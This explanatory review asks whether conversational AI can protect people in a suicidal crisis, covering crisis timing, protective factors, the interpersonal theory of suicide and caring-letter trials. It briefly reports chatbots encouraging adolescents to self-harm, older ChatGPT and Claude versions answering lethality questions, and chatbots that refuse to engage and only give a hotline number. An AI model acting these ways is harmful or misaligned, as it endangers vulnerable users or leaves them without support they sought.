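# Can conversational AI protect people in a suicidal crisis?

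## What a suicidal crisis and a protective factor are

A suicidal crisis is a period, often of hours or days, when a person's suicidal thoughts are intense and the risk of acting on them is higher than usual. Many countries have crisis lines, where trained paid staff and volunteers respond by phone, text or chat. In the United States, anyone can reach one at any hour by calling or texting 988. Some people now tell an AI chatbot what they would tell a crisis line, either instead of contacting one or as well. Whether talking to a chatbot makes harm less likely is an open question.

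People already turn to chatbots in a mental health crisis. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had done so. They also cite an OpenAI estimate which implies that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

A chatbot may help some of these people, harm others, and make no difference to those who would have survived the crisis anyway. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out that for some people a chatbot is the only listener available at that moment. They argue that a chatbot that refuses to engage and gives a hotline number instead may discourage someone from seeking help again. (Several of them work for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot.) The review *Generative Artificial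 Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

### Thoughts, plans, attempts and deaths

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It ranges from a passive wish not to wake up to active thoughts with a plan and some intent to carry it out. A suicide attempt is an act of self-harm, with at least some intent to die, that the person survives. Suicide is a death from such an act. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates in *About Suicide Prevention* that 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024, 4.6 million planned an attempt and 2.2 million made one. That year, 48,824 people died by suicide. Most people who seriously think about suicide therefore do not attempt it in the same year, and most who attempt it survive.

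An older CDC page, *Definitions*, places these events on a continuum from suicidal thoughts to planning, attempt and death. Other people cannot always see this progression. *Symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome and associated risk factors* reports that many people who die by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts when last asked. For that reason, clinicians disagree about what should mark a crisis. *Crisis Concept Re-loaded?* describes one proposed diagnosis, acute suicidal affective disturbance, which centres on a drastic rise in suicidal intent over hours or days. A rival, the suicide crisis syndrome, is based on signs such as agitation, withdrawal from other people, rigid thinking and a sense that the situation is hopeless and cannot change, and does not require stated intent. The dispute matters for chatbots because one that responds only to explicit statements about suicide will miss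 some of the people in danger.

### How long a crisis lasts

The best data on timing come from phone surveys. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan et al., 2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous week. For 42 days, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to. Some surveys came hours apart, and others came every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated desire or intent lasted one to three hours on average. Intent faded faster than desire. A person's current intent predicted later intent for only two to three hours, while current desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours.

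The widely spaced surveys alone would have given an estimate of 9.5 hours for the length of a severe state of suicidal desire. With the ten-minute prompts, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. Participants also differed greatly. For 26 of them, intent appeared only rarely, and half of those episodes, excluding overnight ones, ended within about 50 minutes. Another 15 gave the same answer about intent every time. The peaks could be under-recorded, because someone at their worst point may well ignore their phone.

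Survivors of attempts describe an even shorter period. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Report Calls for Research on 988 Crisis Line Effectiveness* cites a 2001 study in which about seven in ten survivors aged 13 to 24 said that an hour or less had passed between deciding and acting. In India, *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, found a median of 30 minutes. The process took more than two hours for nearly a quarter of people, who were more likely to have seen a health professional recently. Both studies rely on survivors' memories, which show when people made the final decision more reliably than when the trouble behind it began, which may have been years earlier.

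If the most dangerous state lasts an hour or two, a conversation could matter even if it only gets a person through that time. This is the main reason to take short contacts seriously, whether with a friend, a crisis line or software. But it also makes any short contact look helpful, because someone who starts typing at the peak of a two-hour episode will probably feel better two hours later whatever the chatbot wrote.

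Nearly all of this evidence concerns suicide and may not apply to other emergencies. A person who has overdosed needs medical help whatever their state of mind. In domestic violence, the danger comes from someone else, so calming the user does not remove it. In psychosis, sympathetic agreement can strengthen a delusion. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier tests that chatbots do worse than clinicians at responding safely to delusional content.

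### What makes a factor protective

A protective factor is something that lowers the chance of harm, especially among people already at risk. The examples in CDC's *Risk and Protective Factors for Suicide* include coping skills, reasons for living, support from family and friends, a feeling of connection to others, and steady access to good health care. Suicide never has a single cause, and the same page warns that risk factors "may or may not be direct causes" of it. Protective factors, likewise, may or may not directly prevent it.

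*How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* (Kraemer, Stice and colleagues, 2001) defines a correlate as anything that goes together with an outcome, and a risk factor as a correlate that comes before the outcome. A causal risk factor is a risk factor that, when changed, changes the outcome. Suppose dog owners attempt suicide less often than other people. Having a dog may lower the risk, or people with a secure home and some money may be both less likely to attempt suicide and more likely to keep a dog. In the second case, giving people dogs would not prevent attempts, and dog ownership would be what Kraemer and colleagues call a proxy for whatever does lower the risk. Calling a factor "protective" implies that it is causal, but researchers often use the word before they have shown this.

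Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Respondents who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more harmful chatbot behaviour than the others. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the chatbots made people worse or whether people in more distress had different conversations.

Some protective factors lower risk for everyone, while others act as buffers, meaning that they weaken the link between a danger and its result. *Psychological Resilience to Suicidal Experiences in People with Non-Affective Psychosis* gives the example of money trouble, which may lead to suicidal thoughts, but less often in people who feel connected to others. The review *Resilience to suicidality* (2011) examined 77 studies and found strong support for the idea that some psychological traits act as buffers. Some researchers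 call only buffers "protective" and call a factor that helps at every level of risk "compensatory". In *Youth Suicide and Self-Harm*, for example, parental support was associated with fewer suicidal thoughts at every level of adversity, with no sign of extra benefit for the young people who had been through the most.

Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. The table gives suicide attempts in a year per 1,000 people.

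| | People at low risk | People at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| With neither factor | 4 | 100 |
| With factor A | 2 | 50 |
| With factor B | 4 | 50 |

Factor A halves the rate of attempts for everybody. Factor B halves it for people at high risk and does nothing for the others, so B is a buffer. Whether A is also a buffer depends on how its effect is measured. The ratio is the same in both groups, but A prevents 25 times as many attempts among people at high risk, 50 per thousand against 2. Kraemer and colleagues use a hypothetical table to show that whether two factors "interact" statistically can depend on which model the researcher picks, even though the people are the same. The count of attempts prevented is usually the more useful number for deciding where help should go.

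An average can also hide harm to the people in most danger. If a chatbot cut the rate of attempts from 4 to 2 per 1,000 among low-risk users but raised it from 100 to 110 per 1,000 among high-risk users, total attempts in a group of 9,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk users would fall from 136 to 128. Even a large study of ordinary users can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about people in crisis unless it reports their results separately.

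### Relief, referral and survival

Arguments about chatbots and suicide often conflate three claims: that talking to a chatbot relieves distress, that it leads people to other help (such as a friend, a therapist or a crisis line), and, most boldly, that it reduces suicide attempts or deaths. Each needs its own evidence. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, three-quarters of respondents said their conversations were often or very often helpful, and about nine in ten had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support. Yet those suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). The interval is too wide to rule out a real effect in either direction. A one-off survey can establish very little about attempts or deaths, and it cannot include anyone who died.

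One of these claims can also be true when another is false. A soothing conversation might ease someone's distress but also remove their motivation to call a friend. Someone might also get through the most dangerous period by staying in a conversation that is dull or irritating and doesn't relieve their distress.

A proximal outcome is a change during or soon after a contact, such as lower distress or a weaker wish to die. A distal outcome is a later event that matters in itself, in this case a suicide attempt or death in the following months or years. Researchers often use proximal outcomes because nearly every participant can report one immediately, whereas attempts are uncommon and deaths are rarer still. Proximal outcomes can substitute for distal ones only if the two change together. There is particular reason to doubt this for suicidal thoughts, which rise and fall quickly and which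 many people deny having.

Each of these claims also depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the contact. Nobody can observe this directly, and it differs from person to person. Without a chatbot, one user would have called 988, another would have woken a sister, and a third would have sat alone. The fair comparison is with a trained responder for the first user and with no support for the third. Varadarajan and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether AI replaced other support or filled a gap where there was none.

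### Kinds of chatbot and kinds of study

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system built for any task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A person may mention suicide to it minutes after asking about a tax form. Purpose-built chatbots are designed for mental-health support or suicide care. Woebot, an early one, delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Therabot, a newer one, generates its own replies, and experts tuned it for treatment. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* concerns another, in which both people and software help detect suicide risk and bring in clinicians. A good result for one of these purpose-built systems is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would perform, since most people use ChatGPT without a clinician involved.

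The evidence comes from four main kinds of study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to use the chatbot or get something else. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so the chatbot probably caused any later difference between them. The comparison group's results are an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the chatbot group without the chatbot. The weakness so far is that chatbot trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions and to test purpose-built systems, as Varadarajan and colleagues observe.

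In a cohort study, researchers follow people over time and compare those who used something with those who did not. This can cover far more people and much rarer events, but the users chose for themselves, and whatever led them to that choice may explain the result. A survey asks people about their experience, usually once and afterwards. It is a good way to learn why people used a chatbot, but it cannot reliably show what would have happened without it.

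In a simulated test, researchers write messages that a person in crisis might send, give them to a chatbot and grade the replies, so no one is at risk. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI models using 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user's side. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted for directing the person to help. Tests like this can expose a bad reply before it reaches anyone, but nobody has yet shown that a good score predicts what happens to real users at high risk.

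## What research on protective factors has found

Four protective factors are relevant to what a chatbot could do for someone in a suicidal crisis: connection to other people, reasons for living, access to care, and less access to lethal means. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it concerns suicidal thoughts rather than attempts or deaths.

### Connection, reasons for living, care and means

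*Understanding suicide risk within the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) framework* (Glenn, Kleiman and colleagues, 2017) combined 134 long-term studies published before 2015. Each study measured a psychological or biological factor, then recorded later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Of the 460 results, only 49 concerned protective factors.

The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of the outcome. The first three rows come from Glenn and colleagues, and the last comes from *Effects of Depression-Associated Factors across Outcomes*, a supplementary table from another meta-analysis.

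| | Ideation | Attempts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All protective factors | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 0.86 (0.80–0.92) | 0.81 (0.65–1.02) |
| Social protective factors | 0.95 (0.69–1.31) | 0.90 (0.78–1.04) | 1.19 (0.80–1.77) |
| Problems of attachment, such as loneliness and isolation | 1.63 (1.29–2.06) | 1.88 (1.52–2.32) | 1.10 (0.77–1.57) |
| Social and interpersonal problems | 1.59 (1.30–1.95) | 1.46 (1.25–1.70) | 1.32 (1.01–1.73) |

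Taken together, protective factors were associated with somewhat fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts. The figure for attempts weakens to 0.92 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. The figure for deaths is about as low, but it is based on only ten results and is compatible with no association. Social protective factors, a category that includes self-esteem as well as support from others, had no clear association with any of the three outcomes, but loneliness and isolation were associated with more thoughts and attempts. The two meta-analyses differ on whether loneliness and isolation are associated with deaths, and the one that found an association was based on only six results.

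Van Orden, Witte and colleagues (2010) are more confident. In *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide*, they list social isolation among the six best-supported risk factors for suicide. But they ranked factors by how many studies had found an association, without accounting for the size of the association or the number of studies that found none.

Evidence that a factor is linked to suicidal thoughts does not show that it is linked to suicide deaths. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites a meta-analysis in which patients with mood disorders who had suicidal thoughts were not significantly more likely to die by suicide than those without such thoughts (odds ratio 1.49, confidence interval 0.92 to 2.42).

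Van Orden and colleagues cite a 1983 study of reasons for living among people who had seriously considered suicide. Fear of suicide counts as one of these reasons, and people who had never attempted suicide reported more of it than those who had. This result concerns attempts, but the researchers asked about fear after the attempts, and an attempt may itself reduce fear.

Glenn and colleagues left out treatment and people's surroundings, so their figures don't cover access to care or to lethal means. The review *Protective factors of suicide and suicidal behaviour relevant to emergency healthcare settings* lists access to mental health services as a protective factor, but in a definition, not as a finding. Van Orden and colleagues cite data showing that people who lose access to one means of suicide do not typically switch to another. If so, and if the worst of a crisis passes within hours,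 putting distance between a person and the means could save a life without changing how the person feels.

### The interpersonal theory of suicide

Thomas Joiner set out the interpersonal theory of suicide in 2005, and Van Orden, Joiner and colleagues later made it precise enough to test. It is meant to explain why isolation is dangerous and why so few people who think about suicide attempt it.

The theory has three main parts. Perceived burdensomeness is the belief that one is a liability to the people one cares about, together with self-hatred. Thwarted belongingness is loneliness combined with a lack of relationships in which care runs both ways. Acquired capability is a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance for pain, which people develop through repeated exposure to painful or frightening events, such as childhood abuse, combat or an earlier attempt. The theory links them in four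 steps:

1. Complete burdensomeness or completely thwarted belonging is enough, by itself, to cause a passive wish to be dead.
2. The two together, with hopelessness about either ever changing, cause an active desire for suicide.
3. The desire turns into intent in people who have also lost some of their fear of death.
4. Intent is most likely to lead to a lethal or near-lethal attempt in people who can also tolerate the pain.

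Desire is fairly common on this account and capability less so, and only the small group with both is in the greatest danger.

Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *The interpersonal theory of suicide*, tested these links across 122 samples. The combination of burdensomeness and thwarted belonging was associated with suicidal ideation, and the combination of both with capability was associated with the number of past attempts. Both effects were modest, and other combinations of the same variables did about as well, which supports the theory's choice of variables more than the way it combines them. The result on attempts has a further weakness, because the attempts happened before the feelings were measured. Someone may feel like a burden because of what an attempt put their family through.

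*A systematic review of the predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory* (Ma, Batterham and colleagues, 2016) found that the link between burdensomeness and ideation was the most robust of the theory's predictions, though many of the studies were one-off surveys or relied on students. In *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk*, a more recent one-off survey, thwarted belonging had no association with suicide risk once the analysis also included burdensomeness. Long-term studies also support the link. Glenn and colleagues put burdensomeness in a small group of factors taken from theories of suicide, along with feeling trapped and unbearable psychological pain. After correction for unpublished studies, this group had odds ratios of 4.92 for ideation and 3.43 for attempts, far above most other groups. But those figures rest on ten results, none of which concerned deaths.

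Fewer studies have tested the full sequence. Joiner, Van Orden and colleagues (2009), in *Main Predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory of Suicidal Behavior*, found that the three parts together helped distinguish suicidal young adults who had just made an attempt from those who had only thought about it. But they measured capability by the number of past attempts, which would predict new attempts under almost any theory. According to *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, nobody has tested the whole model in adolescents.

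The main criticism is that the theory looks for the causes of suicide almost entirely inside the person. *The emperor's new clothes* (2019) finds it surprising that researchers who agree that suicide has many causes and depends heavily on context should embrace a theory with three psychological factors. Van Orden and colleagues can answer that unemployment, illness and family conflict raise risk largely by making people feel like a burden. Even if they are right, a chatbot can offer only conversation, which might relieve that feeling less than finding the person a job would.

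### Why weak predictors can still matter

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from fifty years of research on predicting suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and suicide deaths. Single factors predicted all three only slightly better than chance. No broad category of factor predicted them much better than the rest, and prediction had not improved over the fifty years.

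In a commentary for psychologists, Franklin and Ribeiro put random guessing at about 50% accuracy and the best single factors at not much more than 60%. They argue that a cause can never be stronger than the association it produces over time, so every factor in the existing theories must be a weak cause at best. If they are right, a chatbot that made people less lonely could prevent very few deaths.

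A factor can predict suicide poorly and still account for many deaths. Suppose that 500,000 of a million people are isolated, and that isolation doubles the yearly risk of suicide from 10 to 20 per 100,000. In a year, 100 isolated people and 50 others would die by suicide. If someone had to guess which of two people had died, choosing the isolated one and tossing a coin if both or neither were isolated would be right 58% of the time, which is close to what Franklin and Ribeiro call slightly better than random. Yet ending the isolation would reduce yearly deaths from 150 to 100.

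An association can also understate a protective effect. Suppose treatment reduces suicide attempts among the people who receive it from 20 per 1,000 to 10, and healthier people outside treatment also make 10 per 1,000. A study comparing the two groups would find no association, even though treatment prevented half the attempts in the first group. Studies of access to care are especially prone to this problem because the people who get care are often the most unwell.

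The studies in the 2017 meta-analysis lasted nearly ten years on average, whereas suicidal intent can rise and fade within hours. Van Orden and colleagues also expect burdensomeness and belonging to vary over time. Researchers can therefore learn little about a person's state during a crisis from a loneliness questionnaire completed years earlier.

Suicide is rare, which makes it even harder to identify who will die by it. Van Orden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of a hopelessness questionnaire that flagged 80% of the people who later died by suicide, but also 58% of those who did not. If 10 in 10,000 patients were going to die by suicide, it would flag 8 of them along with about 5,800 others. Franklin and Ribeiro hope that algorithms combining hundreds of factors will do better, and cite one that predicted suicidal behaviour with about 90% accuracy. For deaths, though, *Passive Sensing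 in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* cites a review in which, for most prediction models, at most 1 in 100 people flagged went on to die by suicide. These findings are not a reason for clinicians to ignore isolation or hopelessness in a patient.

A strong association also does not show that feeling like a burden causes suicidal thoughts. Severe depression could cause both, and thinking about suicide could make a person feel more of a burden. Testing for a causal effect would take a randomised trial of something that reduces the belief that one is a burden. For connection, the trials of caring letters (short messages of concern sent over months) come closest to such a test.

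### What a chatbot would have to change

To protect someone through connection, a chatbot would have to increase their contact with people who care about them or be a connection itself. The second is difficult under Van Orden and colleagues' definition of belonging, which requires caring for someone else as well as frequent, pleasant contact. A chatbot can provide the contact, but it doesn't need looking after.

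Reasons for living are easier to influence through conversation. Someone in crisis may not think of a reason they would readily give on another day, and a chatbot could ask about it. To protect them, the reason would have to still matter to them after the chat ended, at least until the worst of the crisis had passed.

A chatbot improves access to care if the person receives care they would otherwise have missed, and showing a hotline number is only a first step. Limiting access to lethal means also requires action outside the chat, often with help from somebody nearby. A chatbot can help with this, but it can also do harm. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which older versions of ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about lethality.

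Acquired capability for suicide builds up over years, and one conversation is unlikely to reverse it. But Van Orden and colleagues think that mentally rehearsing an attempt adds to it. If so, a chatbot that lets a user go over a plan repeatedly could raise the risk, even if the user finds the conversation a relief.

### A listener who cannot be burdened

Burdensomeness leads to two opposed predictions about chatbots. The first is that people who would have told nobody may tell a chatbot. People who believe they are a burden have a reason to keep quiet, since they think telling a friend would add to the load. A chatbot doesn't lose sleep or have worries of its own, and not wanting to burden others was the most common reason for using AI in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. Once someone voices the belief, it can be challenged. Van Orden and colleagues hold that it is mistaken in the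 vast majority of cases and that therapy can change it. Their theory also implies that relieving either burdensomeness or thwarted belonging is enough to stop active suicidal desire, so a chatbot would only need to weaken this belief for one night, even if the person remained lonely. Having told a chatbot, the person might also find it easier to tell someone close to them.

The opposing prediction is that a man who thinks his family would be better off without him may, after months of confiding in a chatbot, have less human contact and the same belief. The chatbot's patience doesn't show that he is wrong about his family, because a chatbot cannot be burdened. When he confides in it to spare them, he acts as though the belief were true. His family don't get the chance to tell him he is wrong, and they see less of the distress that might have made them step in.

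Some experiments that Van Orden and colleagues cite indirectly support this second view. Researchers told randomly chosen participants that they would probably end up alone later in life. This made them more eager to connect with others, but not with people who had rejected them or whom they would not meet in person. The participants were not in a suicidal crisis and the experiments predate today's chatbots, but the results suggest that contact through a screen may not meet the need that loneliness creates.

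The second view is too strong if it means that only the family can change the belief. Therapists are not family either, and they are paid to be patient, yet they can help a client question the belief and then test it by talking to the people concerned. A chatbot could attempt the same. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people talk to someone they had been avoiding after the chat or go back to the chatbot the next night. Among Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents, those who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported relying on AI more than the others did. This fits the second prediction, but people in more distress may simply rely more on whatever is available.

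## Trials of caring letters and other brief contacts

Researchers use the term "caring contacts" for caring letters and later versions sent by postcard, text or email, none of which require anything from the recipient. According to Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, in *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, caring contacts remain one of the few strategies with evidence that they prevent suicide deaths. That evidence comes mainly from one trial, which the psychiatrist Jerome Motto began in San Francisco in 1969. The trial's reliability matters here because if a few kind sentences from a near-stranger can keep people alive, sentences from a chatbot might too.

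### Motto's letters

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) gives the full results. Between 1969 and 1974, the research team interviewed 3,005 people in nine psychiatric inpatient units, all admitted because they were depressed or suicidal. Each interview took two to four hours. Thirty days after discharge, the team checked who was in treatment. They randomised only the 843 patients who had refused treatment or dropped out, of whom 389 received letters and 454 received no further contact.

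The letters came from the person who had interviewed the patient. A typical one mentioned that some time had passed since the patient was in hospital, added "we hope things are going well for you", and said a reply would be welcome. Staff typed each letter individually, varied the wording and responded to anything the patient had written. They avoided asking for information or suggesting that the patient do anything. They sent letters monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for four more years, 24 in all.

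The table shows the running total of suicides in each group.

| Years since discharge | Letters (389 people) | No letters (454 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 3 | 9 (2.3%) | 19 (4.2%) |
| 4 | 11 (2.8%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 5 | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 10 | 19 (4.9%) | 25 (5.5%) |
| 15 | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

After two years, the suicide rate in the letters group was about half that in the control group. Seven people who got letters had died by suicide, compared with about 14 who would have died at the control group's rate. If the letters caused the difference, they prevented one death for every 58 people who received them.

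The gap had closed by year 14. Motto and Bostrom's summary gives a lower suicide rate in the letters group "in all five years", but this is true only of the running total. The rate for each separate year was lower in the first three years. In the fifth year, four people in the letters group died by suicide and nobody in the control group did, although letters were still arriving every three months. Motto and Bostrom suggest that the protection wore off as the letters became less frequent and then stopped. The letters may also have delayed some deaths without preventing them, or the early gap may have been partly due to chance.

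With so few deaths, the difference could well be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.043 covers only the first two years and comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the direction the researchers hoped for. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The difference over the full five years was not statistically significant.

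Another concern is that the groups were unequal, at 389 and 454. Random assignment with equal odds would rarely split 843 people so unevenly, and Motto and Bostrom do not explain the difference. They counted everyone who was "contacted at all" as part of the letters group, so it is unclear how they counted people assigned to letters whom the staff could never reach. Leaving those people out would make the letters look more effective than they were, because patients who are hard to find seem to be at high risk. Among the 223 who had died within 30 days of discharge or whom the team could not trace, 15.7% died by suicide within five years.

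The 1,939 patients who accepted treatment had a higher five-year suicide rate (6.2%) than the people who refused it and got no letters (4.6%). Motto and Bostrom suggest that the patients who accepted treatment may have been more severely ill, so treatment probably did not cause the difference.

### Postcards, texts and emails

*Postcards from the EDge project* (Carter, Clover and colleagues, 2005) tested a cheaper version of caring letters on 772 people in Australia whom a hospital had treated for one form of deliberate self-harm. All received ordinary care, and the researchers randomly chose 378 to also be offered eight postcards over the following year. Some declined, but the researchers still counted them in the postcard group, which would tend to understate any benefit.

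Within a year, 15.1% of the postcard group and 17.3% of the control group had harmed themselves again and needed hospital treatment, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the postcard group had fewer repeat episodes, 101 against 192. The incidence rate ratio, which compares episodes per person, was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.87).

In a 2013 follow-up, Carter and colleagues reported the same pattern after five years. About a quarter of each group had at least one repeat episode, but the postcard group had 252 episodes in total, compared with 484 in the control group. Five people in the postcard group and six in the control group had died by suicide, too few to show whether the postcards affected suicide deaths.

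A small number of women account for almost all of the difference. Over the five years, 25 women in the control group had three or more repeat admissions each, 345 in total. The postcard group had 16 such women, with 119 admissions. Chance could have produced much of the gap by putting a few of the most frequently admitted women in the control group. The trial did not show that postcards reduce the number of people who harm themselves again, though halving the number of episodes would be a real benefit for women like these.

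Other postcard trials had mixed results. Carter and colleagues describe a trial of 2,300 people in Iran that found fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts after a year. Another, in New Zealand, stopped early with 327 of a planned 700 participants. Its apparent benefit weakened considerably after the researchers adjusted for how often participants had harmed themselves before the trial.

Katherine Comtois and colleagues randomised 658 US soldiers and Marines at risk of suicide to standard care with or without caring texts. The Military Suicide Research Consortium's summary, *Military Continuity Project (MCP)*, reports that the texts made no difference to the main outcomes, current suicidal ideation and suicide risk events at 12 months. But fewer people who got the texts had any suicidal ideation during the trial (80% against 88%) or attempted suicide (9% against 15%).

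Later accounts of this trial conflict. *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)*, a paper about a newer text-message trial, says that Comtois's trial found no significant effect on suicidal ideation, attempts or emergency visits. The lower rate of attempts is encouraging, but it was a secondary result in a trial whose main outcomes did not improve, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

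David Luxton and colleagues tested caring emails with military personnel and veterans. They found no benefit for hospital readmissions or self-reported suicide attempts, but their trial was too small to rule out a useful effect.

### Letters to people who had called a crisis line

The largest study of caring letters took place at the Veterans Crisis Line, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). From June 2020, the service posted nine cards over a year to veterans who had contacted it. Each envelope also contained a card listing the crisis line's number and other sources of help. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) reports two comparisons, only one of which was randomised.

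The randomised comparison was between cards signed by a clinician and cards signed by a fellow veteran. Among 94,310 veterans, 7.56% of those who got a clinician's cards attempted suicide within a year, compared with 7.40% of those who got a peer's. The signature had no detectable effect on deaths or use of health care either. Because everyone got cards, the comparison cannot show whether the cards helped.

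The researchers compared 87,926 card recipients with 139,576 other people, most of whom had called before the programme began. Attempts were almost equally common, at 7.7% with cards and 7.8% without. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly attempts occurred in the two groups, was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09). Taken at face value, this interval rules out a reduction of more than about 5%.

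This result calls for some caution because the COVID-19 pandemic began shortly before the programme did. The researchers had planned to use a method that separates the two effects, but the data did not meet its assumptions, so they relied on statistical adjustment. They also note that recipients used more VA care, so the VA could have recorded more of their attempts, hiding a benefit.

Their finding on care also depends heavily on adjustment. After adjustment, recipients were more likely to use outpatient mental health care (hazard ratio 1.19, confidence interval 1.17 to 1.22), but in the raw figures they were less likely to (70.9% against 75.1%). The reversal is plausible, since fewer recipients had been in such care the year before (58.5% against 64.9%), although it is weaker evidence than a randomised difference would be. The study also cannot separate the effect of the kind words from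 that of the phone numbers in the same envelope.

A University of Washington press release, *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis*, attributes the findings on attempts and care to "the clinical trial", although both come from the comparison with earlier callers. The news site MDedge, in *What Effect Can a 'Caring Message' Intervention Have?*, describes a later analysis of 186,514 callers to the same line. The analysis again linked the letters to greater use of outpatient care, but not to suicidal acts or deaths from any cause. The increase in care appeared in veterans with and without signs of elevated psychiatric risk.

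Reger and colleagues planned to examine suicide deaths once causes of death were available, though they expected too few for a firm answer. The study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Are Caring Letters from other Veterans or counselors more effective* (2020), gives September 2026 as the intended publication date for further results but lists only the 2024 article. The ISRCTN analysis plan also describes a second randomised comparison, still to be reported, in which veterans who contacted the line again after their year of cards got either three more or none. This will be a fair test of extra cards, but everyone in it has already had the first set.

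### What the combined trials show

Reger and colleagues report that Skopp and colleagues combined earlier trials of caring contacts and found fewer suicide attempts one year after randomisation, but not after two. Motto's trial, which counted deaths rather than attempts, also showed its largest difference early on.

A newer meta-analysis looks more favourable but covers a much broader range of help. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) includes 36 randomised trials with 9,552 participants, all of whom had attempted suicide. It does not include the trials by Motto, Carter, Comtois and Luxton. Across 23 trials, people who got brief help had lower odds of another attempt (odds ratio 0.72, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Across 15 trials, their suicidal ideation was lower by a fifth of a standard deviation (−0.20,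 confidence interval −0.36 to −0.05), a small effect.

Many of these people got much more than a letter. Seventeen of the 36 trials tested brief psychotherapy, with an average of five sessions of about 80 minutes. Eleven tested remote contacts such as calls, letters and postcards. Homan and colleagues give no separate result for remote contacts, stating that none of those trials was eligible for that analysis. Yet at least six of them must be among the 23 trials in the main result, because there are too few trials of other kinds to reach 23. The figure of 0.72 therefore doesn't estimate the effect of letters alone.

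Their table of individual trials marks most of the eleven remote-contact trials as not effective, and one of its few "effective" ratings is doubtful. It belongs to a British pilot, led by Kapur, in which people received a leaflet, phone calls and letters after self-harm. In *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations*, Milner, Spittal and Kapur (2016) record that the people who got the contacts harmed themselves significantly more often than the others.

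Even for brief psychotherapy, the separate result for suicide attempts was inconclusive (odds ratio 0.75, confidence interval 0.49 to 1.14), though suicidal ideation fell slightly. Correcting for trials that may have gone unpublished also weakened the overall result for attempts, to an odds ratio of 0.84 (0.61 to 1.15). Homan and colleagues give that correction little weight because it is unstable when trials differ this much, and other checks found no clear sign of missing trials.

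### How a letter might work

If letters do prevent some suicides, it matters how they do it, because the possible explanations have different implications for messages from software. A 2026 review, *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, concludes that it is still unclear why some forms of follow-up contact work better than others.

Motto thought the letters helped because they made people feel connected to someone who had not forgotten them. About a quarter of the recipients wrote back appreciatively. One called the letter writer "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and took this as proof of sincere interest. A person's persistence is convincing because it takes effort, but a program can keep sending messages indefinitely with almost none. If Motto was right, an automated message should help less once the recipient knows that nobody chose to send it.

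The veterans' cards are a partial test of this idea, because the people who signed them had never met the recipients. Reger and colleagues suggest that this may have weakened the effect. Suicide Prevention QUERI, a VA research programme, describes an earlier survey of 154 psychiatric inpatients in which veterans most wanted such messages to come from a mental health counsellor or their primary care doctor, and preferred post to email or text. But in interviews for *Qualitative Evaluation of a Caring Letters Suicide Prevention Intervention*, many veterans who had received the crisis line's cards could not remember who sent them, yet described in detail how the cards had made them feel. This suggests that a known sender may matter less than people expect.

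The two programmes also differed in ways unrelated to the sender. Motto's patients had all refused or left treatment, and they got up to 24 individually typed letters. The veterans got nine cards based on templates, and about 70% of them saw a mental health professional as outpatients during the year. Letters may help most when people hear from nobody else, and the same could be true of a chatbot.

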